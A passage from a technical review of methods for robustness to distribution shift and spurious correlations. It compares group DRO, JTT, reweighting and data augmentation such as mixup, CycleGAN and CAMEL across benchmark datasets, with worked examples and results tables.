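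Wrong labels are still a problem with a fixed error set. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, 48 images would be mislabelled, almost as many as there are images of waterbirds on land. An early-stopped network would probably misclassify most of them, and JTT would then repeat each one 100 times.

### Why these methods still need some group labels

JTT uses no group labels for the training data, but it does use them in the validation set, to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. CVaR also did much worse. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways to select a model without group labels, such as picking the one with the lowest CVaR on validation data, and found none satisfactory.

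The validation set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth was still 993 images, and accuracy did not fall. The main difficulty is therefore knowing which spurious feature to label, rather than doing the labelling.

Some information from outside the training data is unavoidable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will remain reliable. Suppose a bird's shape and its background each match the label in 95% of images, with independent exceptions. Nothing in these images shows whether the task is to recognise birds or backgrounds. JTT would upweight the exceptions to whichever feature the network learned first, even if that feature was the genuine one.

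More recent methods change how they infer the groups but still use group-labelled validation data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, argue that groups inferred from a separate first network may not suit the network that uses them, so they infer groups from the network being trained. For each class, ProME averages the network's features to get a prototype. An image's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. An image with an unusual background should have a low margin. ProME splits the training set at the median margin and penalises the network if rescaling its outputs would lower the loss in either half. It then fits a new last layer to several saved versions of the network and keeps the version with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

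A median split separates the groups only weakly. Even if every waterbird on land were in the low-margin half, they would make up 2.3% of it, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. ProME also makes more use of the group-labelled validation data than JTT does, because it fits the last layer to them as well as using them for selection. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, up from 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. But they took the other methods' results from the original papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

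### Wrong or ambiguous group labels

Even a few wrong group labels do disproportionate damage to a rare group. Suppose annotators record the wrong background for 2% of the images in Waterbirds. About 21 waterbirds on water would then join the 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land and make up 28% of that group. If these easy images had a loss of 0.1 and the true members had a loss of 1.5, the group's measured average loss would be 1.11, and group DRO would give the group less weight than it should.

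Sometimes no single label is correct, as when a photograph shows both a lake and its shore. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let an image belong partly to several groups. They train a classifier to recognise the spurious feature from a small set with group labels, and use its probabilities for the remaining images. If it gives a landbird's background a 60% probability of being water, 0.6 of the image's loss counts towards landbirds on water and 0.4 towards landbirds on land. With $Q_{ig}$ for the probability that image $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\tilde n_g=\sum_iQ_{ig}$ for the effective size of the group, the objective is

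$$\min_\theta\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_iQ_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}.$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, this is group DRO with the adjustment for group size.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that ambiguity matters in these datasets. The saving in labels is clearer: with group labels for only 5% of the validation set, the method reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA, where JTT scored 76.0% and 82.2%. On CelebA, it used 988 labelled images, while group DRO used 182,637. Someone still has to choose the spurious feature, and the classifier has to recognise it from few examples.

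### A second spurious feature

The groups may also omit a spurious feature. Suppose the target $y$ is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and three features each equal $y$ plus independent noise. The noise has a variance of 1 for the bird's shape and 0.25 for both the background and a photographer's watermark. Since shape is the noisiest feature, least squares gives it the smallest coefficient. If we then reweight the data to make the background independent of the label, the background's coefficient becomes zero and the other two increase. The last two columns show the average prediction for a waterbird when one of the spurious features indicates a landbird.

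| Training | Shape | Background | Watermark | Prediction, background reversed | Prediction, watermark reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reweighted by background | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.50 |

Reweighting fixes the model's reliance on the background, but most of the reduction in the background's coefficient is added to the watermark's. The model now misclassifies the average waterbird when the watermark is misleading, which it did not do before. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal this if the groups are defined only by background and the watermarks in the test set still match the labels.

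Li and others reported this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, summarises their finding: when a method mitigates one shortcut, models depend more on others. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) concludes that the usual tests confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts, but not that it uses features relevant to the task.

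The linear example gives one mechanism, but it assumes that the features are independent given the label. If watermarks were more common on photographs of lakes, reweighting by background would also weaken the link between watermark and label. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that there has been no theory of when the effect occurs. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to suppress several shortcuts at once in transformers, raises the possibility that a weak shortcut reduces a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves the interaction an open question.

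Groups defined by every combination of features quickly become too small. If 95% of waterbirds carried the expected watermark whatever their background, only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would lack it. Each additional binary feature doubles the number of groups, and the groups still omit features that nobody has thought of.

### When helping one group harms another

Even with correct groups, one model may be unable to perform well on all of them. In a simple example from Hashimoto and colleagues, half the users have the value −1 and half have 1, and a model must predict a single number $\theta$ for everyone, with squared loss. At $\theta=0$, both groups have a loss of 1, and any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. Suppose users leave more often when their loss is high, with a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ staying each round, and equal numbers of new users join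 both groups. If one group becomes slightly larger, ERM moves $\theta$ towards it, more of the smaller group leaves, and the next $\theta$ is even closer to the larger group's value. Under these assumptions, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. DRO with a large enough uncertainty set prevents this by keeping $\theta$ at 0.

Reweighting can also shift errors onto a group that was previously better off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, study a common scheme for fairness that gives an example from group $s$ with label $c$ the weight

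$$w=\frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}.$$

In the weighted data, group and label are independent. In Waterbirds, this would remove the spurious correlation between background and bird type. In medicine, however, a disease may really be more common in one group and remain so when the model is in use.

Suppose 20% of patients belong to a minority with a prevalence of 13.5%, and the prevalence among the rest is 10%. The overall prevalence is 10.7%, so the minority's positive cases get a weight of $0.107/0.135\approx0.79$ and its negative cases get $0.893/0.865\approx1.03$. In logistic regression with group membership as an input, this lowers the predicted log-odds of every minority patient by about 0.26. A predicted risk of 55% would drop to 48%, below the usual threshold of 50%. The shift is largest for small groups because the overall prevalence is closest to that of the largest group.

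Ionescu and colleagues tested this on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six conditions. They used six classifiers: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows, in percentage points, how reweighting changed the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that the model misses.

| Classifier | Higher-prevalence minority | Higher-prevalence majority | Lower-prevalence minority |
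|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | +6.2 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Neural network | +5.8 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

The false negative rate of the higher-prevalence group rose with every classifier in every condition where prevalence differed. The lower-prevalence group's rate fell, except that it did not change when that group was the majority and the classifier was a decision tree. For a higher-prevalence minority, the share of positive cases that logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' rates narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the minority doing worse. Overall accuracy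 changed by less than 0.1 points, too small a change to reveal the harm.

The simulations had no spurious features, and the classifiers received the group as an input, which an image classifier usually does not. The weights were also fixed, so the results do not carry over directly to group DRO, which would increase a group's weight if its loss became the highest. Ionescu and colleagues suggest using a separate decision threshold for each group as an alternative way to equalise the rates of missed cases, but they did not test it.

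Whether the shift is harmful also depends on the labels. For example, Ionescu and colleagues note that doctors may under-record postpartum depression among ethnic minorities because they screen them less often. The recorded prevalence in the minority is then too low, and reweighting partly corrects the error by raising the group's predicted risk. If the records are accurate and prevalence is higher in the minority, the same formula lowers the predicted risk and the model misses more cases.

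## What happens when the two families are tested on the same shifts

Several large comparisons include both families. Researchers usually test augmentation without a consistency loss and define groups for reweighting in several ways. The results depend strongly on the kind of shift.

### Three large comparisons

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on six image datasets. Four show simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys. The other two are Camelyon17 (tissue slides from five hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras). They built the shifts themselves, using a label and one other attribute from each dataset. For a spurious correlation, they took images in which the attribute was correlated with the label and added a small number $N$ of images in which it was not. For low-data drift, they kept only $N$ images with certain attribute values,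 and for unseen data shift, they set $N$ to zero.

The study's design limits what it can show about the two families. Wiles and colleagues ran AugMix without its consistency loss and included JTT but not group DRO. They also trained their baseline network on rare attribute combinations more often than ordinary training would, so the results compare each method with a reweighted network rather than with plain ERM.

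Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained 1,330 models on five datasets, starting from seven pre-trained networks. Every method in their main comparison used ordinary augmentation, such as crops, flips and colour changes, so the comparison tests whether group DRO adds anything to augmentation. They also tried mixup and their own variant, GroupMix, which gives more weight to labels from small groups.

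In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. In their main results, no method had attribute labels, which mark the spurious features, so group DRO treated each class as a group. The augmentation methods were mixup and LISA, a version of mixup that uses attribute labels to choose which examples to blend. Without those labels, LISA and mixup gave identical results.

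### Spurious correlations

In the study by Wiles and colleagues, augmentation with CycleGAN performed best under spurious correlation. CycleGAN is an image generator that learns to change one attribute of a picture and keep the rest. For example, it might learn to make a slide from one hospital look like a slide from another. Wiles and colleagues trained the classifier on generated images, choosing each image's attribute value at random. If the generator were perfect, the attribute would no longer predict the label. They took the technique from an earlier method, CAMEL, but left out its worst-case objective to measure the effect of augmentation alone.

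This kind of augmentation needs attribute labels, as group DRO does, but it adds variety that reweighting cannot. If only ten training images break the correlation, resampling just repeats those ten, whereas a generator can make a counterexample from every image in the training set.

Ordinary ImageNet augmentation (random crops and colour changes) and pre-training on ImageNet also helped consistently. JTT did not consistently beat the baseline. This is weak evidence against JTT, because the baseline was already reweighted and Wiles and colleagues fixed JTT's extra weight at 20 instead of tuning it for each dataset.

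The table gives the results of Liu, Xu and colleagues, averaged over their seven pre-trained networks. All four methods include ordinary augmentation.

| Dataset and score | ERM | Mixup | GroupMix | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 82.5% | 83.9% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
| Satellite images, worst region | 36.6% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
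| iWildCam, new cameras (F1 score) | 35.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 |
| DomainNet, new image style | 45.8% | 44.7% | 44.2% | 37.8% |

Waterbirds is the only dataset here with a strong spurious correlation, and group DRO did best on it with six of the seven networks. Its average lead over ERM was 5.5 points. ERM sampled the four groups equally in this experiment, so the lead measures group DRO's gain over fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar lead of 3.4 points for the same comparison.

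Liu, Xu and colleagues also report that augmentation raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 80.7% with the default network. This comparison is misleading because the lower figure matches the result that Sagawa and colleagues published for ERM without balanced sampling, so the 17-point gain combines the effects of augmentation and reweighting.

Group DRO loses much of its advantage without suitable groups. When Yang and colleagues used only the classes as groups, it scored 73.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 77.5% for mixup and 69.1% for ERM, whose standard deviation was 4.7 points. On CelebA, class-based group DRO scored 68.3%, while mixup (57.8%) and ERM (57.6%) scored about the same.

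The same issue probably explains a poor result for group DRO on text. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers trained on texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label. The test set reversed these percentages. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with standard deviations over five runs.

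| Training | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 ± 3% | 37 ± 6% | 51 ± 5% | 57% |
| Mixup | 84 ± 3% | 37 ± 4% | 52 ± 3% | 58% |
| LISA | 87 ± 4% | 42 ± 5% | 56 ± 3% | 62% |
| JTT | 87 ± 1% | 38 ± 4% | 49 ± 6% | 58% |
| Group DRO | 84 ± 3% | 36 ± 9% | 50 ± 5% | 57% |
| Repeating rare combinations | 87 ± 2% | 47 ± 4% | 58 ± 4% | 64% |
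| Discarding common combinations | 87 ± 2% | 47 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% | 65% |

Simple balancing did best on average, even though it discards about 60% of the training texts. Group DRO did no better than ERM. DeconDTN extends DomainBed, a toolkit in which group DRO treats each source as one group. If Tan and colleagues kept that definition, no weighting of the groups could remove the correlation between source and label, as with the coloured digits grouped by source. Their worst-group accuracy also seems to use sources as groups, because it changed almost linearly with the strength of the correlation in the test set, whereas accuracy within a fixed combination of source and label should not depend on how common that combination is.

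*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared methods for correcting spurious correlations and found that group DRO generally gained less than two methods closer to augmentation and consistency losses. One, CFKD, generates altered images that change the network's prediction and trains on them with corrected labels. The other, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to a direction in its activations that represents the spurious feature. The paper suggests that there may have been too few minority examples to represent their groups, which would limit any method that only reweights them.

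### Rare attribute values and rare labels

Under low-data drift, Wiles and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet was consistently the best method. CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation and most of the methods designed for new domains also helped somewhat. When they shrank the whole training set but kept the share of rare cases fixed, hand-written augmentations did badly, while pre-training and CycleGAN still helped.

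Yang and colleagues found that reweighting helps mainly with rare labels, rather than rare attribute values. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which some labels and some attribute values are rare, group DRO with classes as the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. Other ways of balancing the classes gave almost the same result, while mixup lowered accuracy to 37.4%. On another set of chest X-rays, where some attribute values were rare but no label was, neither group DRO (67.4%) nor mixup (66.8%) matched ERM (68.6%).

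CheXpert also accounts for 60% of the overall gain. Over all 12 datasets, class-based group DRO averaged 64.5% and ERM 59.9%, a gain of 4.6 points. Over the 11 datasets other than CheXpert, the average gain is 2.0 points.

To find out why the two shortages behave differently, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, then balanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

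| Main shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare labels | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute values | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When a label is rare, ERM learns usable features, but its classifier predicts the common label too often, which balancing the classifier corrects. When an attribute value is rare, the features may be inadequate, and a new classifier cannot fix them. Balancing the features gains only 1.1 points, so the experiment is better evidence of where reweighting fails than of how to fix it.

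The satellite images are a realistic example of this shortage, with 34,816 training images from Europe but only 1,582 from Africa. Neither group DRO nor blending images made much difference. In the results of Liu, Xu and colleagues, the four methods differed by about one point on the worst region, less than the typical variation between runs.

### Attribute values that are absent from training

Augmentation's advantage is clearest when the test set contains attribute values that are absent from the training set. Wiles and colleagues ranked their 19 methods on each dataset, and pre-training and ImageNet augmentation were most consistently near the top. The other hand-written augmentations and CycleGAN also ranked well. This fits the argument about support, since an operation that changes colours can produce colours that the training set lacks.

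The benefit depends on the operation, and no single operation helped reliably. Colour jitter, a random change of colour, was essential on two synthetic datasets in which the new attribute value was an object's colour, but it reduced accuracy on the cell images in Camelyon17. Colour in a stained slide varies between hospitals, but it may also carry information about the tissue. Inverting an image's colours helped on two of the synthetic datasets and hurt on two other object datasets and on iWildCam.

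The difficulty also depends on which attribute is the label. When Wiles and colleagues had networks predict the colour of a shape and tested them on new shapes, every method was almost perfect. The methods differed clearly on the reverse task of predicting the shape when the colour was new.

Results on WILDS are consistent with these findings. Liu, Xu and colleagues first used the default network for each dataset and did not combine group DRO with augmentation. On slides from a new hospital, group DRO reached 68.4%, and ERM reached 70.8% alone, 82.0% with augmentation and 91.8% with mixup. The standard deviation was about 7 points for all except mixup, where it was 0.7. When every method used augmentation and better pre-trained networks, group DRO and ERM did about equally well.

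On iWildCam, where the test photographs come from new cameras, group DRO had about half the F1 score of the other methods, even with augmentation. It was also 8 points behind augmentation on DomainNet, where the test images come from a new style, such as paintings. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that group DRO suits small datasets with easy tasks. But iWildCam also has 323 groups, one for each camera location, and far more classes than Waterbirds or Camelyon17. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

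Yang and colleagues found that no method, including mixup, consistently improved on ERM under this kind of shift. On one of their datasets, which contains ImageNet photographs with altered backgrounds, mixup scored 76.9% and ERM 76.8%. Mixup does not separate objects from backgrounds, whereas copies with random backgrounds helped in the ImageNet-9 experiment by Huang and colleagues. The negative result therefore applies only to the methods that Yang and colleagues tested.

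The results on another dataset, NICO++, are hard to interpret. Two methods scored exactly 33.3% in the worst group in all three runs, and another scored 25.0%. The worst group probably contained only a few test images, so one different prediction could have changed the ranking.

### Why one constraint cannot suit every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a theoretical reason for such inconsistent results. Many methods add a penalty that makes a network's features $\phi(x)$ statistically independent of an attribute $A$, such as the background. Two common versions are

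$$\phi(x)\perp A\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi(x)\perp A\mid Y.$$

The first version requires the features to have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, while the second requires this only among examples with the same label $Y$. Which version is correct depends on why the attribute and the label are correlated.

In Waterbirds, the type of bird influences the background. Most training images with water show a waterbird, and very few of those with land do. A perfect bird detector therefore outputs "waterbird" more often on water than on land. This violates the first constraint, so enforcing it would make the detector worse. The detector satisfies the second constraint because its outputs do not depend on the background among birds of the same type.

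The opposite can happen when a hidden cause affects both the attribute and the label. Suppose that patients need treatment if a scan shows a fracture or they have an illness that the scan cannot show. The fracture and the illness are independent, and each has a probability of one half. Patients with the illness go to hospital A and the others to hospital B. Fractures are then equally common at both hospitals, so a perfect fracture detector satisfies the first constraint. But among patients who need treatment, everyone at hospital B has a fracture and only half of those at hospital A do, so the detector violates the second constraint.

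Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence constraint of this kind is valid for every type of shift, so any method that always uses the same one must fail on some dataset, even if only one attribute changes. In their method, CACM, the user specifies how each attribute relates to the label, and this determines which constraints are applied. On photographs of toys whose lighting was correlated with the label, the correct constraint gave 85.4% accuracy, while three incorrect or less complete versions gave between 72.7% and 79.7%.

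The theorem doesn't directly cover group DRO or a consistency loss between paired images, since neither imposes one of these independence constraints. If the two images in each pair differ only in the spurious attribute, a consistency loss avoids the choice between the constraints by training the network to give the same output whatever value the attribute takes. Tan and colleagues prove that, under their causal assumptions, such a network has the same expected loss however the relation between source and label changes, provided the labels' overall frequencies stay the same. The difficult part is making such pairs, and for group DRO it is defining groups whose mixtures include the shift.

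Kaur and colleagues also tested two shifts at once. They added weather effects to half the training images in Waterbirds and to all the test images. In two other experiments, colour or lighting was spuriously correlated with the label and the object's angle changed. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the Waterbirds experiment and average accuracy for the other two.

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Group DRO | CACM |
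|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 66.0% | 74.2% | 70.4% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds with weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 53.1% | 70.5% |
| Digits, colour and rotation | 25.2% | 21.1% | 25.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys, lighting and angle | 64.0% | 57.1% | 62.3% | 69.6% |

Adding weather lowered mixup's accuracy by 9.5 points and group DRO's by 17.3. But mixup did worse than ERM on the other two combinations of shifts, so its advantage does not extend to combined shifts in general. CACM did best each time, partly because it used information about the shift that ERM and mixup did not. Group DRO's 70.4% on the original Waterbirds is far below the 88% to 91% in other studies. Kaur and colleagues also built their experiments on DomainBed, so they may have used training domains as group DRO's groups instead of combinations of bird and background.

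### What makes comparisons unfair

One of the largest differences between these studies is how they define the groups, although all of them call the method group DRO. Other choices can change the results as much as the choice of method does.

One such choice is how researchers select a model. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy each selection rule lost on six datasets, compared with a rule that used group labels. Choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points on average and 30.9 on CheXpert. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class lost only 1.8 on average and needs no group labels. A method selected with group labels can therefore look much better than an equally good one selected by overall accuracy. Group labels in the training data helped group DRO, which can use them, but not ERM or JTT.

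The studies also differ in the validation data they used to select models. Kaur and colleagues used data from the test distribution. For most of their shifts, Wiles and colleagues used data from the training distribution, as someone preparing for an unknown shift would have to. Results can be unstable when the validation and test data differ. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier test that rotated the test digits but not the validation digits, and accuracy varied by 8 to 10 points across random seeds. The paper's remedy was to rotate the digits in both sets, which reduces this variation but makes the test easier to prepare for.

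Pre-training can matter more than the choice of method. In the Waterbirds results of Liu, Xu and colleagues, a vision transformer with ordinary augmentation and balanced sampling scored 76.3% after pre-training on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 88.5% after pre-training on a larger version with about 14 million images. Group DRO scored 92.6% with the transformer pre-trained on the larger version, and between 86.6% and 88.1% with the other six networks. A study that used this transformer only for augmentation would therefore have ranked augmentation above group DRO. Yang and colleagues also found that larger pre-training datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy. The transformer used by Wiles and colleagues has 86 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so these rankings may not hold for much larger models.

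Methods also differ in how much tuning they receive. Wiles and colleagues tried three learning rates for each hand-written augmentation but 12 combinations of settings for CycleGAN, which may account for part of CycleGAN's lead. Yang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues gave every method 16 random trials. This is fairer, but 16 trials cover a simple method's settings more thoroughly than a complicated one's.

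Methods trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. The JS loss, JTT's first network and CycleGAN's generator each add much more computation than group DRO. Training group DRO for extra epochs to make up the difference might not help, because reweighting can lose its effect in long training.

Even the reweighting baseline includes several methods of balancing the data. Hill and colleagues again found with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, that worst-group accuracy depended strongly on which method they used. Average accuracy was nearly the same for every method, so it would not have revealed a badly chosen baseline.

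Some recent papers limit their comparisons for reasons like these. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) studies shifts within the minority groups, and there compares its method only with others that use known group labels directly. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* leaves out Waterbirds, citing wrong background labels, the small number of waterbirds on land, and scores that are already close to the maximum. Much of the evidence for group DRO comes from Waterbirds, so a small lead there should count for little unless it also appears on other datasets.

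### The evidence for each kind of shift

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier results on corruptions. "Augmentation" includes methods with and without a consistency loss, because the large comparisons do not measure the effect of the loss separately.

| Shift | What augmentation needs | What reweighting needs | Measurements | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Copies that change the spurious feature | Examples that break the correlation, and usually labels that identify them | CycleGAN did best against a resampled baseline. Group DRO added 5.5 points to augmentation and balanced sampling on Waterbirds. Simple balancing did best on three text datasets. | Strong that balancing helps; weak for a ranking of the two families |
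| Rare attribute values | Realistic variety in the rare cases | Enough different rare examples to learn from | Pre-training helped most. Reweighting made little difference on X-rays and satellite images. | Moderate |
| Rare labels | Extra copies of the rare class | Class labels only | On CheXpert, group DRO gained 33.0 points and mixup lost 4.3. | Moderate to strong for reweighting; no test of consistency losses |
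| Unseen attribute values | Operations that imitate the change without altering the label | Features that already work on the new cases | ImageNet augmentation ranked consistently high. Group DRO had half of ERM's F1 score on new cameras. | Moderate for augmentation; fairly strong that group DRO alone is not enough |
| Image corruptions | Operations that resemble the corruption | Corrupted examples in the training data | AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4. These comparisons did not test group DRO on ImageNet-C. | Strong for augmentation; no direct comparison |
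| Two shifts at once | Operations suited to both changes | Groups that cover both changes | Mixup beat group DRO by 11.6 points on Waterbirds with weather, but lost to it on digits and toys. | Weak |

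## Methods that combine augmentation and reweighting

Several methods combine augmentation with reweighting. The two approaches are also closely related mathematically, because distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can be a form of either one, depending on its uncertainty set.

### DRO that moves the training examples

A Wasserstein ball around the training distribution, unlike a KL ball, contains distributions with new inputs, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this to train networks on changed inputs. The Wasserstein distance starts from a cost $c(x,x')$ for turning one input into another. The distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

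$$W_c(P,Q)=\min_{M}\;\mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim M}\big[c(x,x')\big],$$

where $M$ is a plan that matches the inputs of $P$ with those of $Q$. A ball of radius $\rho$ limits only the average cost. Moving every example at a cost of 0.1 therefore uses as much of the budget as moving 1% of them at a cost of 10. The worst case is the plan that raises the average loss most, so it mainly changes examples whose loss rises quickly.

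Searching over all distributions in the ball sounds impossible, but a duality result splits the search into a separate problem for each training example:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)\big]\Big\},$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)=\sup_x\big\{\ell(\theta;x,y_0)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty $\gamma$ and minimise the average of $\phi_\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ penalises changes more heavily and so corresponds to a smaller ball. Each training step begins with the inner maximisation, which changes a training input by gradient ascent to increase $\ell-\gamma c$. The step then updates the model as usual on the changed input, with the original label. The worst case never changes the label, because $c$ is infinite for any such change.

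Suppose a model outputs its input $x$ unchanged, the loss is $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ and the penalty for moving the input from $x_0$ to $x$ is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. An example with $x_0=1$ and $y=0.5$ has a loss of 0.125. At $\gamma=5$, the inner maximisation moves the input to 1.125, where the loss is 0.195. At $\gamma=2$, it moves the input to 1.5, where the loss is 0.5. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the loss outgrows the penalty and there is no maximum.

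More generally, if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$, any $\gamma$ above $L$ makes the inner problem concave, and gradient ascent finds its solution. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then converges to a stationary point, even if the loss is not convex in the parameters. The guarantee needs activations smoother than the common ReLU, and finding worst-case inputs for ReLU networks is NP-hard. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

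The formula also provides a certificate, because for any $\gamma$, the quantity $\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma]$ is an upper bound on the average loss over the whole ball. In the example, a radius of 0.125 and $\gamma=2$ give a bound of $0.25+0.25=0.5$, which is the loss after moving the input by 0.5. These certificates cover small to moderate changes, such as perturbations too small for people to notice.

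### Measuring the distance between features

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, aim for larger changes. Adding colour to a grey digit alters most of its pixels but not its meaning, so they measure distance in the network's last hidden layer rather than between pixels. The cost is $\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x_0)\|^2$, where $g(x)$ is that layer's output.

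For large $\gamma$, this gives an approximation that links DRO to consistency losses:

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\big\|\nabla_{g}\,\ell\big\|^2.$$

Volpi and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which does not affect the argument. The second term penalises the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the features. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen had a similar approximation, but their penalty covered only changes between photographs of the same object.

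The penalty is also a kind of reweighting. With two classes, it is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the recorded label. An image with $p=0.5$ contributes 25 times as much as one with $p=0.9$, and a mislabelled image with $p=0.05$ contributes about 90 times as much as the image with $p=0.9$. The method therefore emphasises hard examples and, like CVaR, mislabelled ones.

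Volpi and colleagues alternate between training the network and adding worst-case copies to the training set. Later copies can start from earlier ones and so move further from the original data. They trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other digit collections. The method beat ERM on three of them, including photographs of house numbers. It worked better when distance was measured between features rather than pixels. Accuracy fell on the fourth collection, USPS, whose digits closely resemble MNIST's. They attribute the drop to training for data far from MNIST at the expense of data close to it.

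They also trained networks to label the parts of street scenes. The gain over ERM was statistically significant whenever all the training images were taken at night, and smaller or less consistent under other conditions. Since nobody knows the size of a future shift, they suggest training several classifiers with different values of $\gamma$ and using the most confident one for each test image.

Neither pixel distance nor feature distance singles out a spurious feature. Replacing a lake with a forest is a large change in pixels, and also in the features of a network that relies on the background. A smaller change that raises the loss might be to make the bird look more like the other class, which would make the label less accurate. Group labels can be used to identify what should change.

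### CAMEL

Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, use group labels to generate the pairs for a consistency loss. Their method, CAMEL, has three steps:

1. For each class, train a CycleGAN to translate images between its groups, for example from waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land. The translated images have to pass for real members of the target group, and translating them back should recover the originals.
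2. Make one version of every training image for each group in its class.
3. Train a classifier with a group-robust loss and a consistency loss on these versions.

CAMEL's robust loss takes the highest group loss within each class and averages these over the classes, whereas group DRO takes the highest loss over all groups. If the worst landbird group has a loss of 0.5 and the worst waterbird group has 0.9, group DRO's loss is 0.9, while CAMEL's is 0.7 if the classes count equally. A class that is hard in all its groups therefore cannot take all the weight.

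For two groups per class, let $p$ be the prediction for the original image, $\tilde p_1$ and $\tilde p_2$ the predictions for its generated versions, and $\tilde m$ their mean. The consistency loss is

$$\mathcal L_c=\tfrac12\Big(\text{JS}(\tilde p_1;\tilde p_2)+\text{KL}[p\,\|\,\tilde m]\Big).$$

AugMix computes a single JS divergence over the predictions for the original image and its augmented copies. CAMEL first compares the predictions for generated images with each other, so visual flaws common to all generated images do not count as differences between groups. A KL term then keeps these predictions close to the prediction for the real image. On Waterbirds, replacing CAMEL's loss with AugMix's lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points.

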